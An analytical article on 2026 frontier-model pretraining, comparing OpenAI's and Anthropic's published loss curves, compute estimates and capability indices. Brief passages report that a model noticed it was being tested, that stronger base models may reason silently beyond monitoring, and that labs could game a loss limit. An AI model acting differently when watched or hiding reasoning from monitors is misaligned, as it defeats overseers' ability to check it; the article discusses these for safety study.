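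OpenAI's own loss data conflict with that last version. In Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's chart, the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, began to improve with GPT-5.3, and was close to GPT-4.5's by GPT-5.5. GPT-4.5's loss is clearly lower than GPT-4o's, so GPT-5.5 can't be GPT-4o's base model with more RL. The 凤凰网 article is also inconsistent, because it mentions a separate base model called Spud, and GPT-5.5 is Spud.

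The loss data deserve more weight than the articles because OpenAI measured its own models on one fixed set of held-out text, while the articles contain no measurements. However, OpenAI concedes that this set is small, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the chart's curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz mentions a worry that the chart doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer, but that change came with GPT-4o, so it shouldn't distort a comparison between GPT-4o and later models.

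OpenAI could still have kept reusing a base model up to GPT-5.2, which would explain the nearly equal losses. The losses would also be nearly equal if it had trained new base models that were smaller or cheaper but no better at prediction.

There is some evidence of new pretraining runs. According to 华尔街见闻, The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had a newly pretrained model code-named Garlic. The model reportedly did well on coding and reasoning tests and included fixes for bugs found in earlier training. Mark Chen is said to have told staff that OpenAI had solved important problems in pretraining, and that a smaller model could now hold knowledge that used to need a larger one. Garlic might be why the loss was already improving at GPT-5.3, though that is a guess. Its training wouldn't count as a larger run in any case, because the aim was to get more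 from a smaller model.

### Spud

Spud is the best-documented new base model of 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly teases a "very strong" model internally* (2026), Altman told employees in a memo that OpenAI had finished pretraining Spud and expected a very strong model within a few weeks. OpenAI was closing Sora, its video app, partly to free chips for Spud. The memo leaked through The Information, but other evidence soon supported it. Firstpost reported that Greg Brockman had described Spud on a podcast as a new base model built on nearly two years of research. On 23 April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) identified as Spud.

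OpenAI has said that Spud was a new base model, but the claim that it was larger comes from analysts. In *The Coding Assistant Breakdown*, also published by SemiAnalysis, Kan, Nanos and Kruse (2026) called Spud OpenAI's first pretraining scale-up since GPT-4.5, which they consider a failure. They explicitly exclude Garlic.

OpenAI and Nvidia both said that GPT-5.5 was "trained" on a cluster of 100,000 Blackwell chips. According to Kan and colleagues, only the RL took place there, and the pretraining never reached that scale. Running 100,000 Blackwell chips for four months at 40 percent utilisation would supply about 10^27 FLOP. If Kan and colleagues are right, and the pretraining run lasted no more than four months, it used less than 10^27 FLOP, which is about three and a half times Nesov's estimate for GPT-4.5.

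The loss data are consistent with a modest pretraining run. Spud did not predict text noticeably better than GPT-4.5, as it should have if OpenAI had used several times GPT-4.5's compute along with two years of better methods. The price per million output tokens did fall, from $150 for GPT-4.5 to $30 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI seems to have matched GPT-4.5's level of pretraining in a model it could afford to put through heavy RL and sell widely.

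OpenAI charged twice as much per token for GPT-5.5 as for its predecessor, GPT-5.4. This would make sense if OpenAI had moved its main product from a small base model to a larger one. But Kan and colleagues point out that customers care about the cost of a finished task, and GPT-5.5 used fewer tokens per task. OpenAI could therefore have charged more per token even if GPT-5.5 was no more expensive to run.

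### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". An AI newsletter roundup, Latent Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), quotes Chen similarly crediting pretraining, RL and post-training. Neither statement specifies how much each area contributed. The announcement gives detailed benchmarks and prices but not the model's number of weights or training compute.

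The figure of ten trillion weights comes from leaks. 凤凰网 traces it to several people who posted in July about a new pretraining base of around 10T, meant to compete with Anthropic's largest models. The article puts Spud at about "4T tokens", but tokens are units of text, so someone probably confused them with weights. It also calculates, conditionally, that Astra would be more than five times the size of GPT-4, based on an estimate of 1.8 trillion weights for GPT-4. The article repeats a prediction that Astra would come out in August, but it came out in September.

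The figure of ten trillion weights is plausible but unconfirmed. DeepSeek, which publishes its models' sizes, released V4-Pro in April with 1.6 trillion weights, and the model uses 49 billion of them for each token. Kan and colleagues believe that the leading closed models are considerably larger. A model with ten trillion weights would also fit in one Blackwell rack with memory left over.

Two indirect signs suggest that Astra is bigger than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model it replaced. One is its price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, which Latent Space puts at 2.5 times Sol's. Price is a poor guide to size, though, because a lab charges what customers will pay. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) also reports that safety monitoring adds 20 percent to the compute OpenAI needs.

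The second sign is how well Astra works without writing out any reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, measured this. According to figures from OpenAI's system card that Latent Space quotes, GPT-5.6 Sol could handle tasks that take a person about 3.6 minutes, and Astra could handle tasks that take 30.9 minutes. RL on long chains of thought doesn't seem to drive this ability, but a larger or better base model could. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thought the jump might reflect a change in scale or in architecture (how the network is built). An architectural change could produce the improvement without a larger pretraining run.

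OpenAI's loss chart shows that pretraining improved, but not whether the runs were larger. Mowshowitz sees a "huge leap" between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, an updated Astra. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) estimates that five to six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2, based partly on a guess about which model produced one of OpenAI's mathematical results. Outside estimates put the largest pretraining runs at three to four months, so gw considers the gap long enough for one or more larger runs after Spud. gw infers this from dates, and nobody at OpenAI has confirmed it.

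### Doug

SemiAnalysis told clients on 9 July 2026 that OpenAI had overcome its pretraining problems and was working on "a much larger model" code-named Doug. The name first became public on 7 August, when *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart et al., 2026) printed part of the note. The excerpt does not include Doug's size or what it was being compared with.

Two days later, the X user ChrisGPT, who follows OpenAI's models closely, wrote that Doug would be the company's largest pretraining run so far, that it was separate from GPT-6, and that it should come out by November. 凤凰网 also reported another X user's guess that OpenAI would train it on Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. Vera Rubin was not yet widely available.

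These three reports can't be counted as independent confirmations, because anyone posting on 9 August could have read the SemiAnalysis article first. The claim about Vera Rubin is also hard to reconcile with the November date, because OpenAI would have had to assemble a very large cluster of brand-new chips, pretrain on it for months and then carry out RL and safety tests. According to 凤凰网, the pretraining had not yet started in August.

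The best evidence that OpenAI has gone beyond GPT-6.2 is an OpenAI chart that includes a model labelled only as internal, with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. This shows that pretraining gains continued beyond the models on sale. The internal model could be Doug, an early version of Doug or something else. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham left it out of their trend line.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's largest models belong to two families, Mythos and Fable. Kan and colleagues list Mythos among the releases between early February and late April 2026, and give Capybara as the code name of Anthropic's newest pretraining run. A draft Anthropic announcement, made public by accident in March, described Capybara as a new tier of model larger than Opus, previously the company's largest, but gave no figure for its size.

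Mythos's price also suggests that it is a larger model. Kan and colleagues put its price per token at about five times that of Opus, though they think Mythos makes up much of the difference by needing fewer tokens to solve a problem. The higher price doesn't imply that Mythos has five times as many weights. Anthropic was short of the racks that run such models efficiently when it first sold Mythos, which may also have raised the price.

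In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) looked for Mythos in a METR chart of unnamed Anthropic models and their scores on AECI, Anthropic's overall measure of ability. Two of the unnamed models had the same dates as public models and scored within 1.7 points of them, so dprkay took each pair to be versions of the same base model. Dprkay assumed that the model labelled Model 4 was Mythos because it scored far above the rest and its date was about right.

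On that reading, the data fit a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before. A larger pretraining run would produce such a jump. But dprkay already expected a jump before redrawing the chart, and better RL also raises AECI.

Kaplan has since published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, which falls like OpenAI's. RL doesn't affect pretraining loss, so the curve is better evidence of improved pretraining than any benchmark score. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from larger runs rather than better methods or training text.

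Smaller Anthropic models may have had new pretraining as well. Opus 4.7, released in April, uses a new tokenizer that can turn the same text into up to 35 percent more tokens. A base model learns its vocabulary of tokens during pretraining, so a new tokenizer usually means the lab redid at least some of that training. But Kan and colleagues found that Opus 4.7 was only a small improvement on Opus 4.6, so new pretraining doesn't necessarily mean a larger run.

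### Google and SpaceXAI

The strongest evidence of a larger run at Google dates from late 2025. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November, and Oriol Vinyals, then one of the leaders of the Gemini project, credited better pretraining and post-training. He said the improvement over Gemini 2.5 was as large as any the team had seen. Patel and colleagues say Google trained the model entirely on its own TPU chips, and treat this as proof that Google had managed the kind of run that OpenAI had not. But Vinyals was describing the model's improvement, not the compute used to train it, and better data and methods could account for the gain.

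The record for 2026 is less clear. In their August article, Kan and colleagues reported that Google had silently cancelled Gemini 3.5 Pro and was promoting Gemini 4 in its place. They wrote that DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had no chance of returning to the top. Google has since released Gemini 4, which is among the strongest public models, so the forecast was at least badly overstated.

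Their reasons also had little to do with pretraining. They pointed to the departure of RL specialists and senior leaders, and to Google's decision to sell Anthropic more than 20 percent of the TPUs it will ship between mid-2026 and the end of 2027. The TPU sale could limit Google's future runs. Site size may also have limited them, since Google's largest site in mid-2026 had only about 310,000 H100 equivalents. Four months there would provide about 1.3×10^27 FLOP, and anything larger would have required Google to link several sites.

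Elon Musk said in November 2025 that Grok 5, SpaceXAI's next large model, would have six trillion weights, twice as many as Grok 4. Unlike the figure for Astra, this number comes from the head of the company, but he was describing a model that did not yet exist. In August 2026, the SpaceXAI model that Kan and colleagues compared with Google's was still Grok 4.5.

### Whether any run filled a gigawatt site

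Epoch AI lists training compute next to the ECI scores in its model table, but its estimates differ almost tenfold even for GPT-4.5, an older model. Nesov has guessed about 10^27 FLOP for the 2026 models. The dates on which the big sites opened offer a rough check on that guess and rule out some larger figures.

| Site | Near full size from | Earliest end of a four-month run at that size |
|---|---|---|
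| New Carlisle (Anthropic) | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI, shared) | June 2026 | October 2026 |
| Abilene (OpenAI) | November 2026 | March 2027 |

No OpenAI model released so far can have had four months of pretraining on the full Abilene site. GPT-5.5 came out before half the site was open. Astra was in its final safety tests by early August, so its pretraining must have ended before then. Even if OpenAI had started pretraining Astra as soon as it finished Spud and used every Abilene building open from April to July, the run would have used about 1.8×10^27 FLOP, six times Nesov's figure for GPT-4.5. That estimate leaves no time for RL, so the real number would be lower. OpenAI could have gone higher by using Microsoft's Fairwater sites, but it didn't say in its announcement where it trained the model.

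Anthropic had the best opportunity to make a larger pretraining run. The first Mythos model came too early for such a run at New Carlisle. The site neared its present size in March, and Kan and colleagues were already writing about the model in April. Fable 5.1, released shortly before Astra, came late enough for a run of about 2.8×10^27 FLOP there, provided that Anthropic finished the RL within weeks and did not need the chips for customers. Such a run was possible, but the new version number doesn't prove that Anthropic trained a new base model.

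No lab has said it pretrained any of these models on a full gigawatt site, and the one large cluster that OpenAI and Nvidia advertised had 100,000 chips, which need about a fifth of a gigawatt. The pretraining runs for the 2026 models were therefore probably larger than GPT-4.5's by a single-digit multiple. A gigawatt of Blackwell chips allows a run of about 5×10^27 FLOP, but models trained at that scale are more likely to be released in 2027.

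## What the published loss curves show

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much compute it used to build its 2026 models, but both have now published how well their base models predict text. These figures are the most direct evidence of whether pretraining itself improved.

### OpenAI's thirteen base models

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki published the loss of 13 OpenAI base models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same files from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. Competitors can learn a lot from such numbers, and Pachocki said this made OpenAI hesitate. He published them to support a proposal that labs agree on common limits, based partly on loss, and not go past each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

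To make each loss easier to picture, the last column of this table gives the single probability that would produce the same loss if the model assigned it to every correct token.

| Model | Released | Loss | Equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37 percent |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40 percent |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40 percent |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42 percent |
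| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47 percent |
| Internal model | not released | 0.732 | 48 percent |

The increase from 40 to 47 percent means that code compressed using Astra's predictions would take up about 16 percent less space than the same code compressed using GPT-4o's. OpenAI took about two and a half years to make that improvement, and nearly all of it came in the final year.

OpenAI's chart also links levels of loss to what the models could do, including new results in mathematics at a loss near 0.76. Lorica notes that falls in loss have also come with advances in reasoning and cybersecurity, and that Pachocki expects a similar burst of discoveries in AI training methods as early as 2027. When the chart came out, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which loss. The chart therefore shows what models could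 do at each level of loss they reached, but it is a poor guide to what they could do at 0.70.

### METR's two lines

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham plotted the losses against the models' release dates and fitted two straight lines with a break between them in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would have needed six and a half years to get from GPT-4o's loss to Astra's at the earlier rate, and 11 months at the later rate.

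The multiple of seven depends on how one draws the lines. METR puts the range at about four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

The table above shows why the range is so wide. OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which accounts for most of the fall before 2026. It then hardly moved for almost three years, apart from GPT-4.5. A single line through that whole period averages a sharp drop and a long plateau, and describes neither very well. If METR had started from GPT-4, the early line would have been flatter and the multiple larger. Regardless of these choices, OpenAI's base models improved more in 2026 than in the three years before it.

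The forum user gw accepts the numbers but criticizes the METR analysis for leaving out what gw considers the default explanation, that two years of delayed work arrived all at once.

### Whether the break is an artefact

Ord suspects that the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but does not rule it out. Three features of the measurement could distort the curve, each in a different way.

OpenAI's test set is small, but OpenAI scored every model on the same text, which makes comparisons between the models more reliable. A file full of unusually predictable code lowers every model's loss, so it shifts the whole curve much more than it changes the gaps between models. A small set from one company's codebase could still happen to contain a lot of something that only the newest models predict well.

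A change of tokenizer complicates loss comparisons for the earlier years. OpenAI used the cl100k tokenizer for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, then introduced o200k, which has about twice the vocabulary, with GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary tends to split the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Each of these is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises even if the model is just as good.

If o200k cuts OpenAI's code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.859 on the old tokenizer, a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the loss really improved during the apparent plateau, METR's early line is too flat, and the figure of seven is too high. The fall in 2026 would be unaffected if OpenAI kept the same tokenizer.

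Ord's most specific objection is to using code as the test. Labs have been putting more effort into code, so newer models may have been pretrained on much more of it. Their loss on code would then fall faster than their loss on other text, and the chart would exaggerate their general improvement. Raschka, who takes the chart as proof that pretraining has not plateaued, expects some future gains to come from decisions such as how much code to put in the training mix.

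A related experiment by Patel and Han (2026) shows why this is hard to fix. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, they trained small models on combinations of each year's published methods and each year's public training text, from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on question-answering benchmarks because they decided that loss on any fixed text could not be used to compare models trained on different text. Better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10^19 FLOP, millions of times less than a frontier run, so the split may be different at OpenAI. But if text matters this much, a lab's loss on code will partly reflect what it chose to train on.

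The best evidence against Ord's objection comes from Ivanov, who measured the loss of open-weight models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, using three datasets for each. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and Ivanov concluded that the emphasis on code makes little difference. This is reassuring, but Ivanov did not test any OpenAI models, and the agreement was weaker between single datasets, like the one OpenAI uses, than between the groups of three.

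A measurement problem might therefore explain part of the sevenfold change, but it would have to be very large to explain all of it. OpenAI also found that its models have become able to do more without writing out any reasoning as loss has fallen, which also suggests that measurement doesn't explain the whole change. OpenAI could settle most of the question by repeating Ivanov's procedure on its own models, with several kinds of recent text and an adjustment for the tokenizer.

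### Anthropic's curve

On 4 December, Kaplan replied to Pachocki with the same kind of data for Claude, from the first version to three models Anthropic had not released. The figures in this table come from an account of the post by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | March 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 0.295 |
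| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 |
| Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Fable 5.1 | August 2026 | 0.248 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 0.243 |
| Fable 5.2 | autumn 2026 | 0.237 |
| Internal model | August 2026 | 0.238 |
| Internal model | September 2026 | 0.231 |
| Internal model | November 2026 | 0.225 |

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each lab used its own data and units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Fable 5.2's loss of 0.237 therefore does not mean that it predicts text three times better than Astra, whose loss is 0.761.

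Anthropic's released models show a much milder change in 2026 than the steep downward turn 机器之心 describes. From Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year. From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2, it fell by about 0.031 a year if Fable 5.2 came out in September, as 机器之心 reports, or by about 0.022 a year counting to Anthropic's announcement of the model in November. Measured to the November internal model instead, the later rate is about 0.043 a year, roughly double the earlier one. METR left OpenAI's internal model out of its fit, so comparing released models is fairer. The acceleration also looks sharper if most of the drop before Mythos Preview came in early 2026.

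Techkoll reports a similar interpretation from METR, which updated its analysis after Kaplan's post. METR thinks that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's. It attributes part of the difference to the preceding years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

The Claude figures also help identify which models followed a bigger pretraining run. Fable 5.1 came out late enough for Anthropic to have pretrained it on the whole New Carlisle site, but its loss is only 0.002 below Fable 5's. A run many times larger should have lowered the loss much more, so Fable 5.1's improvement probably came from something else. Fable 5.2 is a better candidate for new pretraining. Its loss almost matches that of the August internal model, which suggests that a base model of that quality existed at least a month before customers could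 use one.

Both labs' best base models are still unreleased. Kaplan says the model with a loss of 0.225 is the strongest Anthropic uses internally, and the gap between it and Fable 5.2 is nearly as large as the gap between Fable 5.2 and Mythos Preview. On this evidence, the gains from pretraining had not levelled off by November.

### What loss leaves out

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after training. Kaplan objects to using it as a limit, mainly because RL makes models much more capable while leaving loss almost unchanged, as a comparison of GPT-4o and o3 shows. A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 on Anthropic's index, AECI.

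Loss and AECI are only loosely connected across Anthropic's own models. Between the August and November internal models, AECI rose 10.5 points, from 175.8 to 186.3, while loss fell 0.013. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained as much over Claude 3.5 Sonnet with no change in loss. The August internal model and Fable 5.2 have nearly the same loss, but Fable 5.2 scores 3.6 points higher, presumably because Anthropic had longer to work on it after pretraining.

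Kaplan also argues that a lab under a limit could easily make its loss look worse than it should. It could change how quickly it lowers the learning rate at the end of training, add a second training objective, or switch to a method that does not predict one token after another. None of these changes has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss, so a lab would lose almost nothing. But to lower its score on a capability index, a lab would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and an auditor could catch the lie.

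Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, describe the extreme case of a model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite, though it could be extremely capable in every other way. They expect auditors to spot a trick that crude but worry about subtler ones. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, cites the tokenizer's effect on loss as another reason not to use loss as a limit.

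Such tricks would matter for a future limit, but they are a weaker reason to distrust the curves already published. The labs trained those models before any limit existed, so they had good reason to want a low loss.

The last of Kaplan's objections is that a limit on pretraining alone would push labs back toward RL, putting a smaller base model through much heavier RL. Kaplan considers this the more dangerous route, because a flaw in one of the thousands of RL tasks Anthropic uses can teach a model bad behaviour, and intensive training makes it worse. Anthropic ran automated tests for misaligned behaviour on four models that went through similar post-training. Their scores, where lower is better, improved with the size of the base model:

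| Model | Misaligned behaviour score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to notice that it was being tested, which might have improved its behaviour. OpenAI, by contrast, worries that a model with stronger pretraining can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, where nobody can monitor it. Kaplan concedes there is evidence for this too.

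Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they still favour a limit on pretraining as one measure among several. Ivanov's result gives a rough estimate of its effect. If the open-weight pattern held at the frontier, freezing loss would at most halve the rate of progress. Anthropic has said that it will delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

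### Why capability scores did not break trend

According to METR, OpenAI's finished models did not start improving faster, though one might expect them to if its base models started improving about seven times faster. Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in the trend in early 2026.

Figures for individual models give an estimate of the mismatch. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its AECI score was 10 points higher. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by 0.141. At the same ratio, that should have added about 50 points, even if RL had added nothing. Astra scored 176.4, only 27 points above o3. Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public configuration, which may have lowered Astra's score by a few points, but not by the missing 23.

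On 5 December, METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich proposed an explanation in a research note, a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. According to Techkoll's summary, a finished model's score depends on both the quality of its base model and how well it uses additional output tokens, so better token use can raise benchmark scores while loss stays about the same. OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they relied on each factor, and both capability indices let a model use as many tokens as are useful.

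The timing fits this explanation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90 percent in April 2024, and that growth in the length of tasks models could finish in METR's tests sped up by 40 percent that October. OpenAI's loss was flat all year. At Anthropic, by nostalgebraist's account, the rate of ECI growth doubled in late 2025, before the clearest falls in the lab's loss. At both labs, finished models began improving faster before base models did.

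If the METR researchers are right, the gains from using more tokens must have slowed in 2026 just as base models began improving faster, or the indices would have risen sharply. That is close to what Ord predicted for RL. But other explanations are possible. OpenAI may have used some of the improvement to make answers shorter instead of better, since GPT-5.5 needed fewer tokens per task than its predecessor. Part of the fall in loss may also be specific to code, as Ord suspects, and so carry over less to a general index. Or a given fall in loss may add fewer index points at the current level than it did in 2024. The published data can't distinguish these explanations, because no lab has reported both its models' loss and their scores at a fixed number of tokens.

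### The missing compute axis

Raschka wants to see OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute instead of dates on the horizontal axis. Models that differed only in scale would then lie on a single line, and any model below it would have gained from better methods or better training text.

GPT-4.5 allows a rough version of this test. It had about ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, and its loss was about 0.034 lower. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by another 0.115. If each tenfold increase in compute lowers loss by 0.034, that drop would take about 3.4 tenfold increases, or 2,400 times GPT-4.5's compute. Using Nesov's estimate of GPT-4.5's compute, the total would be about 7×10^29 FLOP, more than 100 times what the largest site in the world could supply in four months.

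This calculation is very sensitive to the tokenizer. With the earlier example of a 5 percent correction, GPT-4.5's improvement over GPT-4 more than doubles, to about 0.078, and Astra would need only about 25 times GPT-4.5's compute. That is still four times the most OpenAI could have got for Astra from Abilene. GPT-4.5 also benefited from two years of better methods, so the true gain from each tenfold increase in compute was smaller than either the corrected or the uncorrected figure, and larger runs alone can't explain OpenAI's curve.

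When Kaplan's post appeared, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that people overestimate the compute behind the company's models. He said most of the Claude models released in 2026, including ones that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many took far less. 10^26 FLOP is under a third of Nesov's estimate for GPT-4.5, and New Carlisle at its November size could supply it in about three and a half days.

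According to McCandlish, the guess that the 2026 runs were several times larger than GPT-4.5's is wrong for most Claude models. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms have driven most of the recent gains, so a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run. That developer would still need enormous amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic training data and RL.

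Anthropic has a stake in this argument. California and New York use 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for their frontier AI laws, and since June the company has been urging legislators to lower it to 10^25. Saying that its best models fall under the current threshold helps Anthropic make that case. But Anthropic is also telling regulators that those models may escape the rules, which would be an odd thing to invent. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Mythos is the obvious candidate because it seems to be larger than Anthropic's other models.

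## Why pretraining sped up, and what it says about the earlier slowdown

OpenAI's base models improved much faster in 2026 than in the three years before, and Anthropic's probably improved somewhat faster. The loss curves are good evidence of this speedup, but almost no evidence for the common claim that the labs returned to pretraining because RL had stopped producing gains. RL leaves pretraining loss nearly unchanged, so the curves would look much the same whether or not RL was still producing gains.

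At least six causes could have sped up pretraining, and several probably worked together. For each one, the table shows the pattern we would expect if it were the main cause.

| Possible cause | Expected pattern |
|---|---|
| Returns to RL fell | Finished models slow down, then labs move compute from RL to pretraining |
| Labs repaired their pretraining methods | Loss drops suddenly after a plateau, without a matching increase in compute |
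| New hardware arrived | Loss drops after large sites open, at the labs that use them |
| Rivals had better base models | A lab that has fallen behind makes a bigger run soon after a rival's release |
| AI systems sped up research | Progress speeds up gradually as AI agents improve, at every lab that relies on them |
| Better base models made RL more productive | Pretraining and RL grow together |

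### Falling returns to reinforcement learning

Ord expected one or two more jumps from RL before the gains that took little compute ran out. Early in 2026, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* made a forecast based on a similar view. The length of tasks that models could finish in METR's tests was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizeable part of compute spending.

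Progress in finished models did not slow in 2026. The best ECI scores stayed on trend, and Anthropic's models improved faster than before. This counts against the idea that labs returned to pretraining because gains from RL had run out, but doesn't refute it. The forecast covers another year, and better pretraining could have hidden a decline in gains from RL. That is one possible reason why OpenAI's finished models improved only at their old pace while its base models got better.

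The dates fit this cause less well. OpenAI finished pretraining Spud in March 2026 after nearly two years of research, so that research began in spring 2024, several months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. Some of that work therefore predates any large gains from RL. But OpenAI may have decided how big to make Spud much later, with RL in mind.

Kaplan's worry that a limit on pretraining would push labs back toward RL also makes little sense if Anthropic thinks RL is nearly exhausted. Kaplan had a reason to stress how much RL can still do, but the warning is at least evidence of what a leading lab expects.

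### Two years of delayed work

The forum user gw has a simpler account of OpenAI's curve. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its researchers kept finding improvements and its supply of chips kept growing, but no released model benefited from either. Once OpenAI fixed its problems, it put two years of ordinary human research into Spud all at once. It also had far more chips than its pretraining had been using, which gw calls a compute overhang, and used them for a few larger runs that may have overlapped. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but thinks any other explanation has to do better than this one.

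The timing fits this explanation well. Cotra and Denain put the break in OpenAI's curve in February 2026, about a month before OpenAI finished pretraining Spud. Anthropic's curve fits too. The company had no long plateau, and so no backlog to clear, and its loss shows a much smaller change in 2026.

gw's account also implies that OpenAI's recent pace is temporary. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by about 0.149 in three years and eight months, or 0.041 a year. If the work was merely late, that average is closer to OpenAI's true speed than either of METR's two lines, and it is about a quarter of the pace since February. OpenAI's loss should therefore start falling more slowly once the backlog is gone. By November it had shown no clear sign of this, since OpenAI's unreleased model was well below Astra.

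Spud's loss fits this account less well, because it was only about the same as GPT-4.5's. Most of the fall in loss in 2026 came in the seven months after Spud's release, even though Spud supposedly carried two years of research. Some of that research may have gone into getting the same loss from a cheaper model, which would partly explain this. But the later models improved too much for extra compute alone to explain, so new methods or better text kept arriving after Spud. Mowshowitz also dates OpenAI's first improvement to GPT-5.3, which came out before Spud.

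gw's account depends on both repaired methods and new hardware. These are separate causes, but other research suggests why they would arrive together. Patel and Han found that better text had saved much more compute than better model designs since 2019. They think this comparison undervalues design work, because its main contribution was to make larger runs possible. As models and clusters grow, updates to the weights can become huge or shrink to nothing, memory can run out, and training can become too slow to finish. A lab that solves such a problem can make a large run work where the last one failed, which would look like a jump on a loss curve.

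Some methods also help more at larger scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same result at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times less at 3×10^16 FLOP. These runs were tiny, and nobody knows whether the improvements OpenAI made between 2024 and 2026 behave the same way. If they do, a lab that could not scale up also missed much of the benefit of its own research, then gained it all at once when it could.

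New hardware alone doesn't explain the timing well. In February 2026 OpenAI had two of the eight buildings at Abilene, and the site didn't reach full size until November. The new Blackwell racks probably mattered more for what OpenAI could do with a large base model after pretraining. GPT-4.5 came out before those racks were common. Spud had a similar loss but came out when OpenAI had enough of them for heavy RL.

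### Pressure from rivals

A run that ended in March 2026 after three to four months would have started in November or December 2025. So OpenAI could have started pretraining Spud in response to Google's Gemini 3, which came out that November. But the timing is the only evidence for this, and labs spend months on experiments before a large run. Anthropic's Mythos may also have encouraged OpenAI to make a larger base model for Astra, as leaks suggested.

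Competition can make a lab try harder or release sooner, but it doesn't lower loss unless the lab also has the chips and a method that works. OpenAI had wanted a better base model since at least GPT-4.5, so rivals' models may explain its urgency in 2026 but not why it succeeded where it had struggled before. In 2024, competition pushed labs towards RL instead, as they responded to OpenAI's reasoning models.

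### AI systems doing research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic let METR's staff work inside the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal benchmark scores, training data and records of AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

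METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion rests partly on unpublished evidence. The published evidence uses AECI scores, and the estimate depends a good deal on how one draws the trend lines.

| Way of estimating the speed-up at Anthropic | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
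| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR's analysis with every developer's models | 1.4 times |
| dprkay's fit, with a separate jump for Mythos | 1.6 times |

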